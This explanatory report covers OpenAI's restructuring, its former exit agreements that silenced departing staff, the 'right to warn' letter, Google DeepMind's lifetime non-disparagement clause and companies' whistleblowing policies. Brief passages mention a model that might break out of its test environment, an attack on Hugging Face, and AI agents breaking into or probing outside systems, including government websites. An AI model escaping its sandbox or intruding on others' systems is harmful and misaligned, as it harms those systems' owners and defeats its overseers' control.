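In its Charter, a published statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The directors of a normal company would struggle to explain such a decision to shareholders. When Altman testified to Congress in May 2023, he listed nonprofit control, the profit cap and a majority of directors without equity among the safeguards in OpenAI's structure.

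In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have removed the nonprofit's control of its subsidiary. The subsidiary would have become a public benefit corporation and run the business. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have owned shares in it and paid for charitable work in health care, education and science.

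### What the former employees argued

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, was already suing to stop the change. On 11 April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, asked the court for permission to file a brief in the case. Most of them had worked on AI safety, alignment or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025).

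The former employees' first-hand evidence was about hiring. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, they said OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people who worried about safety, some of whom had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic. They also thought that without nonprofit control, OpenAI could no longer credibly promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, because its shareholders would want it to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety".

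Todor Markov, one of the twelve, went further in a separate declaration. He called the Charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff and put no real check on the company. Markov had interests on both sides, since he worked for Anthropic by then but told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. His accusation rests partly on his belief that Altman had lied to employees about the agreements that departing employees had to sign. If Altman did lie, that is a good reason to distrust him, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders never meant what they wrote in the Charter.

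The judge did not let the group file its brief. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) wrote that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help her resolve the legal issues before her. She expressed no view on whether the assertions were true. OpenAI later quoted the rejected brief's praise of the 2019 structure in a letter to California's attorney general.

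*Not for Private Gain*, which appeared later in April, was addressed to state attorneys general, a better-chosen audience because they supervise charities and did not need to show that the plan had injured them personally. Law professors, advocacy groups, three Nobel laureates and ten former employees signed it. Five of the former employees had also signed the brief. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, explained his motive to the Associated Press in an interview carried by Newsday: "I'm worried about who owns and controls this technology once it's created."

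The letter's main legal argument is that, under the plan, the new company's directors would owe the public no enforceable duty. The directors did owe the public a duty under the 2019 structure, and the attorneys general could enforce it. In the new company, only shareholders could sue the directors over the balance between profit and public benefit, and shareholders would mostly want more profit.

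Hedley and his co-signatories also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They imagined a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spent the money on other good causes. They objected that OpenAI had accepted a higher standard, benefited from it, and now wanted to drop it under the pressure that standard was meant to withstand. They did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

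The analogy works only if the nonprofit really had control, and there was already reason to doubt this. When its board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed him, and he returned within days. A petition from nonprofits and labour leaders attributed that support to the employees' financial stakes, a claim OpenAI called outrageous and unsupported. But even if the employees all acted out of loyalty to the mission, the board had less power than its formal authority implied, because it could not make the dismissal last.

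### OpenAI's case for needing the capital

OpenAI replied to the petition in May 2025 with the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI wrote that its founders had expected to fund it through donations, but the cost of computing power made this impossible. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

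Competitors could spend much more than OpenAI. OpenAI pointed out that xAI had raised over $12 billion, that Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion in 2025, and that Google had committed $75 billion. Rivals could also offer investors and employees ordinary shares, which are easier to understand than capped stakes. Many potential investors had declined to join OpenAI's recent funding rounds for this reason, and those who did invest insisted that it change its structure. OpenAI's lawyers argued that if it fell behind, companies without any charitable mission would control AGI.

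This is a good case for ordinary shares, but it doesn't support ending nonprofit control, as Hedley and his co-signatories had noticed when OpenAI made similar arguments earlier. By the time OpenAI sent its reply, it had dropped that part of the plan, announcing on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in charge. It still completed the restructuring, so investors could evidently tolerate nonprofit control, at least in its final form.

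OpenAI also had to assume that humanity is better off if OpenAI reaches AGI before its competitors. The signatories doubted this because of the company's record, which in their view included a broken promise to the Superalignment team, reports of rushed safety testing, and private lobbying against regulation that it supported in public. They added that nonprofit control was the main difference between OpenAI and its rivals, and so the main reason to want OpenAI to get there first.

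### What the attorneys general required

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had been reviewing OpenAI's plans since October 2024, six months before the brief and the letter, and she coordinated the review with Bonta. Her conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and California's appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

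The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, through a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint directors and the power to remove them. The Foundation also owns 26% of the company, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Completes Split into Two Entities*, and will receive more if the company's valuation reaches a set level. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the initial stake at about $130 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft holds 27%.

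The table compares this settlement with the requests in *Not for Private Gain*.

| Request | Granted? | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the organisation building AGI owe a duty to the mission | Partly | The Foundation's directors do. The company's directors must put the mission first only on safety and security |
| Profit and winning the race rank below the mission | Partly | On safety and security, the company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests. On other matters they balance several interests |
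| Attorneys general, directors and parties with a special interest can enforce the duty | Partly | The attorneys general keep their oversight of the nonprofit. The terms create no new right for outside parties |
| Investors' profits stay capped | No | The terms contain no cap |
| The promise to stop competing and assist a rival survives | Partly | The company must publish the Charter and use its principles, but nobody has a specific power to trigger the promise |
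| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No | The terms do not assign ownership. The Foundation gets access to the company's research and models |
| Most directors have no personal interest in the for-profit | Partly | Most of the company's directors must be independent, in the judgement of the company's own board |
| The nonprofit's board has the staff and information it needs | Mostly | The company must provide reasonable services free of charge. The chair of the safety committee sees everything the company's directors see |
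| Directors who undermined the integrity of the decision leave | No | The terms contain no such provision |
| The attorneys general or an independent body oversee the changes | Partly | California's office gets regular meetings and can hire experts to review major transactions at the nonprofit's expense |

The former employees' largest gain was keeping nonprofit control, but that control is not permanent. Under California's terms, the Foundation's board can give up its special shares. It must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control. He could then go to court, but the memorandum gives him no veto.

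Some critics think the nonprofit's control of the business is a formality. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called it "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. The attempt to dismiss Altman may be a counterexample, but it failed, so it does little to support OpenAI's case.

The overlap between the two boards makes Weissman's worry more plausible. Neowin reported that all the Foundation's directors would also sit on the company's board, to avoid fragmented governance. Under Delaware's terms, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and one more director must do the same within a year. The remaining directors supervise decisions they made as members of the company's board. California addresses this with annual training on their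 duties to each board.

Kolter's committee, which belongs to the Foundation, has the strongest power in the settlement. It can halt the release of a model even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The reach of this power depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. Advertising probably counts as ordinary business, in which case the settlement would not have addressed Hitzig's concern. Leike's dispute is harder to classify, because giving chips to a product team looks like a commercial decision but also affects how much anyone learns about controlling the next model.

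The Foundation also has its own interest in revenue. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, presents this as a strength because the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake is worth and the more good it can do. The Foundation plans to spend $25 billion on health research and on technical protection against AI's risks. The protective work fits the original charitable purpose fairly well, but the health research is the kind of general philanthropy that the former employees said could not make up for weaker control.

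### The verdict in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland at the end of April 2026. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He accused Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning the organisation into a for-profit business. In the *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*, his lawyers asked the court to return the gains, including Microsoft's, to the charity and to remove both men from their positions. Musk sought nothing for himself, though he owned xAI and would have gained from a weaker OpenAI.

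The nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. They served only as advisers, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding on 18 May, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). The Miami Herald reported that the jurors thought Musk had known enough to sue years before 2024, so they did not decide his claim that OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

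OpenAI's lead lawyer said that the jury had reached the right result. The verdict rested on a missed deadline and did not settle whether Musk or the former employees were right on the merits, though headlines such as *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) could give the impression that OpenAI had been cleared. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier called it a "toss-up" whether OpenAI had made legally binding promises to Musk, and the trial left that question open. Musk's lawyers vowed to appeal. OpenAI's commitments to California do not depend on his case, and the state can enforce them in San Francisco's Superior Court.

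## Contracts and equity that discourage speaking

Todor Markov believed that Altman had lied about the papers OpenAI gave to departing employees. Until May 2024, signing them meant promising never to criticise the company, and employees who refused risked losing all the equity they had earned. Any count of insiders' warnings from those years therefore leaves out people who had something to say but kept quiet.

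### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

*Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, an online discussion, says that the contract employees signed when they joined OpenAI required them to sign a "general release" when they left or give up even their vested profit participation units, the company's form of equity. The writer relied on press reports and had not seen the contracts. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, so a new employee had little reason to worry about signing one several years later.

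The release that departing employees received went much further. It included a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, obtained a copy in May 2024, and *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, reproduces the main passages of her reporting.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing OpenAI employees had seven days to decide before the documents expired. Business Insider reports that OpenAI resisted when at least two people asked for more time. A week is not long to find a lawyer and get advice on a complicated agreement, especially when millions of dollars could be at stake.

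Someone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. So could someone who signed and later broke the terms, according to a passage from Piper's article that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. A critical remark years after signing could therefore still put the equity at risk.

One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his equity and instead said it could prevent him from selling it. This is a serious threat because OpenAI is a private company whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. He called the threat part of a "legal retaliation toolbox".

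The agreement also forbade people to acknowledge that it existed. This made the other terms more effective, because people who signed could not warn colleagues still at the company about what they would have to sign. It also meant that outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or was unable to voice them. When several prominent employees left in the spring of 2024, outsiders wondered whether they were protesting against a secret and dangerous project.

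### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo did not sign OpenAI's agreement, and risked nearly $2 million in vested equity to remain free to criticise the company, Sayidali and colleagues report. The law gave him little protection. OpenAI backed down only after the press had covered the agreements. Most former employees had given in to the pressure to sign, according to Piper.

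Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, even from people who refused to sign. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. His claim of ignorance is hard to take at face value, because Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed leaked documents containing the equity threat. The signatures don't prove that he lied, since he could have signed without reading closely, but they do mean that the threat had senior executives' formal approval.

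Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed some of the separation agreements. He apologised to staff for the language, which had been standard since 2019, and told them "the team did catch this ~month ago". So some people at OpenAI apparently knew about the problem for weeks before the public did. The agreements also led to a complaint to the US securities regulator.

According to a Bloomberg report cited in the online discussion *OpenAI Fallout*, OpenAI then promised never to cancel vested equity and to release former employees from one-directional non-disparagement agreements, in which only the employee promises not to criticise. It did not promise to release them from mutual agreements, in which the company makes the same promise, or from the ordinary duty of confidentiality.

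The writer in that discussion doubted that every former employee had received the release. This was speculation, but it was hard to check because the secrecy rule would still have barred anyone OpenAI had left out from saying so.

Even former staff who were released from their non-disparagement agreements could remain partly bound. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a web page with statements from former staff, one person describes being free to criticise the company but still forbidden to reveal that the original agreement had existed, or even to say "OpenAI released me". They wrote to the human resources department for permission, which it gave. That suggests OpenAI was not trying very hard to keep the secret by then, but a less persistent person might have stayed quiet.

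### How an unenforceable clause can still silence people

OpenAI might well have lost in court. *Call for Attorneys* describes the agreement as "completely unenforceable, with two caveats", because contract law generally does not allow surprise terms, or new terms that offer nothing in return. Departing employees had already earned their equity, so OpenAI was offering them only what they owned. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reports that one person who had signed later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to hold up.

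But an employee has to consider the cost of finding out. Suppose that someone has signed such an agreement and now wants to warn the public about a model. All of the following numbers are invented:

- Her vested equity is worth $1,000,000.
- There is a 20% chance that the company will act against her if she speaks.
- If it does, she will spend $150,000 on lawyers, which she cannot recover.
- She has a 10% chance of losing the case, and with it the equity.

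Her expected cost of speaking is 0.20 × ($150,000 + 0.10 × $1,000,000), or $50,000. If her lawyer tells her that she is certain to win, the expected cost falls to 0.20 × $150,000, or $30,000, so the clause keeps 60% of its deterrent effect even though it has no legal force.

The average also understates her problem, because she faces a 2% chance of losing $1,150,000. If the equity is most of what she owns, she may reasonably worry about that risk more than the average would suggest. Her position is worse if the company can stop her from selling, because then she, rather than the company, would have to sue. If that raised the chance that the company acts from 20% to 60%, her expected cost would be $150,000.

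Speaking earns her nothing, because an accurate warning mostly benefits other people. She will speak only if she cares enough about them to accept the cost. Kokotajlo did, with more money at stake. But the more doubtful she is about the danger, the less good she can expect a warning to do, while her legal bill stays the same. The clause therefore tends to suppress tentative warnings first. That is unfortunate, because officials could investigate a tentative warning while there was still time to act.

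Not everyone who signed felt this pressure. The person who later received legal advice had assumed at the time that OpenAI could not mean to sue people for saying something true and reasonable. A vague threat like this works best on cautious people who read contracts literally, including quite a few safety researchers.

### The request for a right to warn

Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* less than three weeks after Piper's first article. Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* treated the letter as mainly about OpenAI, though the signatories addressed their requests to all advanced AI companies. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind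 was the only current employee of either company to sign under his own name. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three prominent AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account until governments can oversee them effectively. But confidentiality agreements allow those employees to raise concerns only with the companies that may be causing the problem.

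Sayidali and colleagues use the attack on Hugging Face to illustrate the letter's complaint that whistleblower law mostly covers illegal acts. In their example, an OpenAI employee notices before the attack that a model might break out of its test environment, and tells a government body. It is unclear whether the law would protect the employee, because no crime has yet occurred and an inadequate test environment may not break any law. The law would be more likely to protect a report made after the attack, when the warning could no longer prevent it.

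The letter asks companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property have appropriate protection.
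4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had agreed to much of the letter's request about criticism and vested pay before the letter appeared. Its promises in May 2024 did not cover the requests for anonymous reporting or publication as a last resort. These are harder for a company to accept than giving up a non-disparagement clause, which mostly protects its reputation, because they would let outsiders see its internal evidence.

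Companies can also tolerate more criticism in practice than their contracts allow. Hubinger and Marks backed Coxon while still working at Anthropic, so the company tolerates at least some open criticism from senior staff. This is little evidence of what a junior employee could do, or of the terms on which people leave. As OpenAI's case shows, someone can read their employment contract carefully and still not learn what the exit papers will contain.

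### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

In early November 2026 the Washington Post reported a similar dispute at Google DeepMind's offices in Britain. The newspaper had seen a contract with a non-disparagement clause that continued indefinitely after employment ended, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). The clause binds some UK staff, who signed it as part of their employment terms rather than when they left, so in principle they could have known about it from the beginning.

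Many Google employees evidently had not noticed a clause in their contracts restricting criticism of the company. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries and told the BBC on 21 October, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life." Current employees then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

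On the same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit over military work, posted wording from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said the agreement "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. He said he had formally raised this with Google in September and nothing had changed. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quotes his view that their contracts made colleagues afraid to discuss AI safety and military uses.

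Dozens of employees joined a discussion of the clause on an internal messaging platform, and some posted a "1984" emoji, a reference to George Orwell's novel. Two of them spoke to the Post anonymously because they feared the company would act against them. One argued, in comments carried by NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, that the public deserves to know about the technology's harms and that "often this is the only way that people find out".

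A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson then said that Google had recently removed the post-employment restriction from the terms for new hires. Existing contracts stay as they are, and Google has not said whether it will amend them. The change lets new employees criticise the company after they leave, but not while they work there.

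Employees want Google to delete the clause from the old contracts as well, and the worked example helps explain why an assurance is not enough. If Google's promise cut the chance of action from 20% to 5%, the expected cost of speaking would fall from $50,000 to $12,500. But employees would have to rely on one executive's message for the rest of their lives, and a later management could change its mind. Deleting the clause would remove nearly all of the remaining risk, and Google would give up almost nothing if it never intends to use it. The example exaggerates the pressure at Google in one respect, because these employees have complained about the clause itself and not about a threat to their vested shares.

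Google probably could not enforce the clause against a genuine whistleblower, since British law voids contract terms that try to prevent a protected disclosure. But plenty of criticism is not a protected disclosure, and an employee may not know what qualifies. One person who spoke to the Post suspected that this uncertainty was the purpose: "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people". The explanation may instead be innocent, since companies reuse old templates and nobody at Google may have thought about this clause for years, but the effect on a nervous employee is much the same.

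Liguori and Kirsch both spoke despite their contracts, so the clause does not silence everyone. But both had already resigned, and nobody can count the people who read the clause and decided to say nothing.

Other contract terms can make it harder to leave. DeepMind has used non-compete clauses, which stop former employees from working for a rival for a period. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who now leads AI work at Microsoft, said that staff wrote to him every week "in despair" about these clauses and their notice periods. He works for a competitor and would presumably like to hire some of them, so he is not a neutral source. Google answered that its contracts were in line with market standards, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. A non-compete clause does not restrict what people say, but someone who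 expects months without work in their field has another reason not to resign in protest.

### What employers can reasonably keep secret

AI developers need some confidentiality to protect themselves from competitors and attackers. Some of what safety teams know would also be dangerous to publish, such as the exact questions that get a model to help with a biological weapon. *A Right to Warn* accepts much of this, since it asks for trade secrets to be protected and says that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

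Employers can also point out that insiders make mistakes. As Spider's Web notes, criticising a company does not make an employee an impartial judge of it. He may misjudge a risk, lack the business context, or simply dislike a lawful decision. Google says that staff can take concerns to senior leaders through dedicated channels, and that its policies forbid retaliation. If those channels work, they can correct some mistaken alarms before the alarms reach a newspaper. But they do not fully meet the letter's request, because senior leaders are neither regulators nor an independent organisation.

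These are good reasons for non-disclosure agreements, but they do very little to justify non-disparagement clauses. A company can protect its training methods by forbidding people to reveal them, and forbidding a former employee to call the company reckless adds no further security. The possibility that critics are wrong does not justify a lifetime ban either, because the company can answer them in public, usually with more evidence and a larger press office than they have.

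A mutual agreement not to criticise, made in return for extra severance pay, is easier to defend because departing employees are paid for it and can refuse without losing anything they have already earned. OpenAI's version lacked this defence because it threatened to take away money that people already owned. Keeping that agreement secret protected no technical information. Even an agreement made for extra severance may deprive the public of a warning that it would have valued more than the company valued the silence.

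Confidentiality is a harder question when the secret is evidence of danger. Suppose a tester finds that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, and managers release it anyway. She could tell the public that the model failed a biological safety test without publishing the questions or answers. This would reveal a confidential result, but it would not give anyone instructions. She could also give the full details to a regulator able to assess them and keep them secret. The company therefore has a much weaker case for withholding the details from a regulator than for keeping them off the internet.

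The employer's objection is strongest against publication as a last resort. The signatories want protection for people who publish confidential information after other processes have failed, but they do not define failure. If a board carefully considers an insider's concern and rejects it, she may feel that the process has failed while the directors think it has worked. A company could make such disagreements less likely by agreeing in advance what counts as failure, such as 60 days without a reasoned answer from the board or the regulator.

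## Raising a concern inside the company, and what has followed

A deadline for the board to answer a concern is useful only if the concern reaches the board. Most concerns start with a conversation with a manager. A few go on to a compliance officer, a committee of directors or an anonymous channel, which California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to provide. Of those developers, OpenAI has published the fullest account of this route.

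### A concern's route through OpenAI

OpenAI first published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the row over its exit agreements, and revised it on 12 January 2026. Suppose a safety tester there thinks a model is about to launch with too little protection against misuse. OpenAI (2026) would prefer her to raise the concern in ordinary meetings with her manager and the launch team, because judging a technical risk takes a lot of context. If that fails or she feels uncomfortable doing it, she can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports.

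Compliance then consults experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already handling the matter, and take it no further. Otherwise it can pass the concern to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises those leaders on dangerous capabilities) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Under the policy, Compliance decides where the concern goes, so the tester has no right to put her case to the committee herself.

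Compliance checks whether the right people are making the launch decision with enough information. It doesn't decide whether the launch is safe. This is reasonable, because compliance staff are poorly placed to overrule researchers on a technical question, and an employee who loses an argument should not automatically get a veto. But it means the channel works much better for risks that leaders don't know about than for risks they have accepted. Most of the insiders who have resigned publicly were complaining about risks their leaders had accepted.

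OpenAI handles misconduct reports more formally than safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. A safety concern gets no formal investigation and no deadline, although Compliance will tell the employee when it finishes its review. The tester would therefore do better if she could show that a manager had intentionally broken a safety policy, which counts as misconduct, than if she thought the policy itself was too weak.

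### What the other companies have published

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish their reporting policies. At that time, OpenAI was the only frontier developer that had done so, according to WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblowing organisations. Anthropic followed in December 2025, but published only its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets the tests and safeguards required for stronger models. The table compares the main terms of Anthropic's policy, as described in AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), with those of OpenAI's.

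| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services. Former employees where EU law requires it | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators |
| On what | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the RSP. Unpublished policies cover other misconduct |
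| To whom | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line. Compliance can escalate a safety concern as far as the board's committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or Anthropic's president if the report is about that officer |
| Anonymity | Yes. OpenAI says it cannot see identifying metadata and can send questions through the hotline | Yes, through a system run by the outside company NAVEX |
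| Duty to answer | Deadlines for misconduct, none for safety concerns | A promise to monitor and review the system. AIWI mentions no deadline |

OpenAI's policy is broader than Anthropic's. Someone at Anthropic who believed the company was following the RSP, but that the RSP was too weak, would have nothing to report under the published policy. Jacob Coxon's objection to racing would not be covered either. Anthropic's officer is also in an awkward position, because he receives complaints about breaches of a policy he is responsible for carrying out. However, AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring its own reporting system, and the first to publish without a scandal or a regulator forcing it to.

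OpenAI revised its policy a month later, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier companies. AIWI had evaluated the 2024 version with outside experts and sent OpenAI its findings, so the campaign probably had some effect on the revision.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing or only fragments by December 2025, so outsiders can't properly compare them on the same five points. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it has a non-public policy covering only its own employees, which would leave out contractors. An engineer can't learn from Google's assurance about its internal channels whether senior leaders have to reply.

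The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, bases its grades on company surveys and public documents. It gives Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades also cover each company's legal structure, so they are only a rough guide to its reporting channels. Specifically for protecting reports about AI safety, four of the nine companies in the index scored between 6 and 10, and the other five scored zero.

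A written policy may mean little in practice, as Meta's case shows. The index calls the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but says that the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, faces a $50,000 fine each time she promotes her memoir or disparages the company. Her case is not about AI, but an AI researcher at Meta would be sensible to take note of it.

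An AI engineer of Palestinian heritage has brought an employment claim against Google in Britain, saying the company dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies that it fired him for expressing opinions. The index lists no known retaliation by Anthropic since the summer of 2025. That could mean that Anthropic treats critics well, that nobody there has tested this, or that any disputes have stayed private.

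### Whether staff know and trust the channels

The best evidence on staff attitudes comes from AIWI, but it is limited. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports interviews with current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and concludes that a large share neither know nor understand their company's reporting system. It gives no sample size or percentages. AIWI also campaigns on the issue, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues.

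The individual answers still help explain why someone might avoid a hotline. One insider found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers automatically learned which of their staff had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. If so, taking the training could lead a manager to suspect that an employee was about to complain.

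The companies could produce better figures with little effort. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". AIWI would like companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many they resolve, and how many people leave after making one. It says none of the major AI companies publishes such figures, although 54% of about 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on their cases.

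American financial regulation gives a rough idea of the risk of retaliation. According to AIWI, three-quarters of the people who won whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021 had first tried to raise the problem internally, while 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. Award winners are a small and unusual group, so the two figures can't be combined into a reliable measure of the added risk. If they did describe the same population, internal reporters would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of the others (95/75 divided by 5/25). Part of any gap would also arise because an employer can't punish a report it never hears about. The figures still give an insider a reason to get legal advice before using an internal channel.

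### The complaints about Altman in 2023

Employees sometimes get their concerns to the directors, and the best-known case almost ended Altman's career at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave few details at the time.

In 2025, Ilya Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit that, while he was also a director, he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. Two of the company's most senior people evidently did not trust its ordinary channels with a complaint about its chief executive.

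The complaint persuaded the board to dismiss Altman, but staff support for him soon reversed the decision. Sutskever himself came to support Altman's return, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, and Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

OpenAI announced that month that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed Altman's dismissal. The firm found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, but concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed Sutskever's memo. But both the summary and the memo indicate that the complaint was mostly about honesty and management, so people who remember the episode as a revolt over dangerous technology are reading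 too much into it.

A chief executive's honesty matters for safety indirectly, because a board can supervise a risk only if he tells it the truth. A director who doubts his honesty has reason to act even when no particular model looks dangerous. The directors acted, but they did not explain themselves well enough to win the employees' support. A future board with a stronger complaint might hesitate after seeing what happened to this one.

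### Warnings about model testing in 2026

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises the report alongside that month's disclosures that AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including government websites.

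If the report is right, the warnings reached people with the power to act and still failed, so better hotlines would not have helped much. Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance might even have found nothing wrong, because senior decision-makers had heard the concern and made a choice.

OpenAI has answered similar criticism from David Robinson by saying that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. It had done both in the days before the Times report, pausing the training of its most capable models on 25 September and announcing on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are evidence that OpenAI can put safety ahead of its release schedule. But they followed a summer of break-ins, so they reveal little about how executives treat a warning before anything has gone wrong. The written warnings, their dates and the executives' replies would settle most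 of the dispute.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner, April 2024

Three disputes at OpenAI involve people who lost their jobs after raising concerns. The order of events is weak evidence of retaliation in all three, because safety staff raise concerns so often that almost any dismissal will follow one. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* also points out that most of OpenAI's staff are employed at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without proving a good reason.

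Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team and was an ally of Sutskever. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 along with another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation into leaks. Aschenbrenner has said he had earlier warned the board in a memo that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and that the company told him the memo was one reason for his dismissal. OpenAI has said his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

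He also disputes the alleged leak. He says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Researchers routinely ask outsiders for comments, but a document its author considers harmless may still contain something the company wants to keep secret. Nobody outside can tell who is right without seeing the document and the rules that applied to it at the time.

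### The executive who opposed "adult mode", January 2026

Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, opposed OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI fired her in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the firing was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone.

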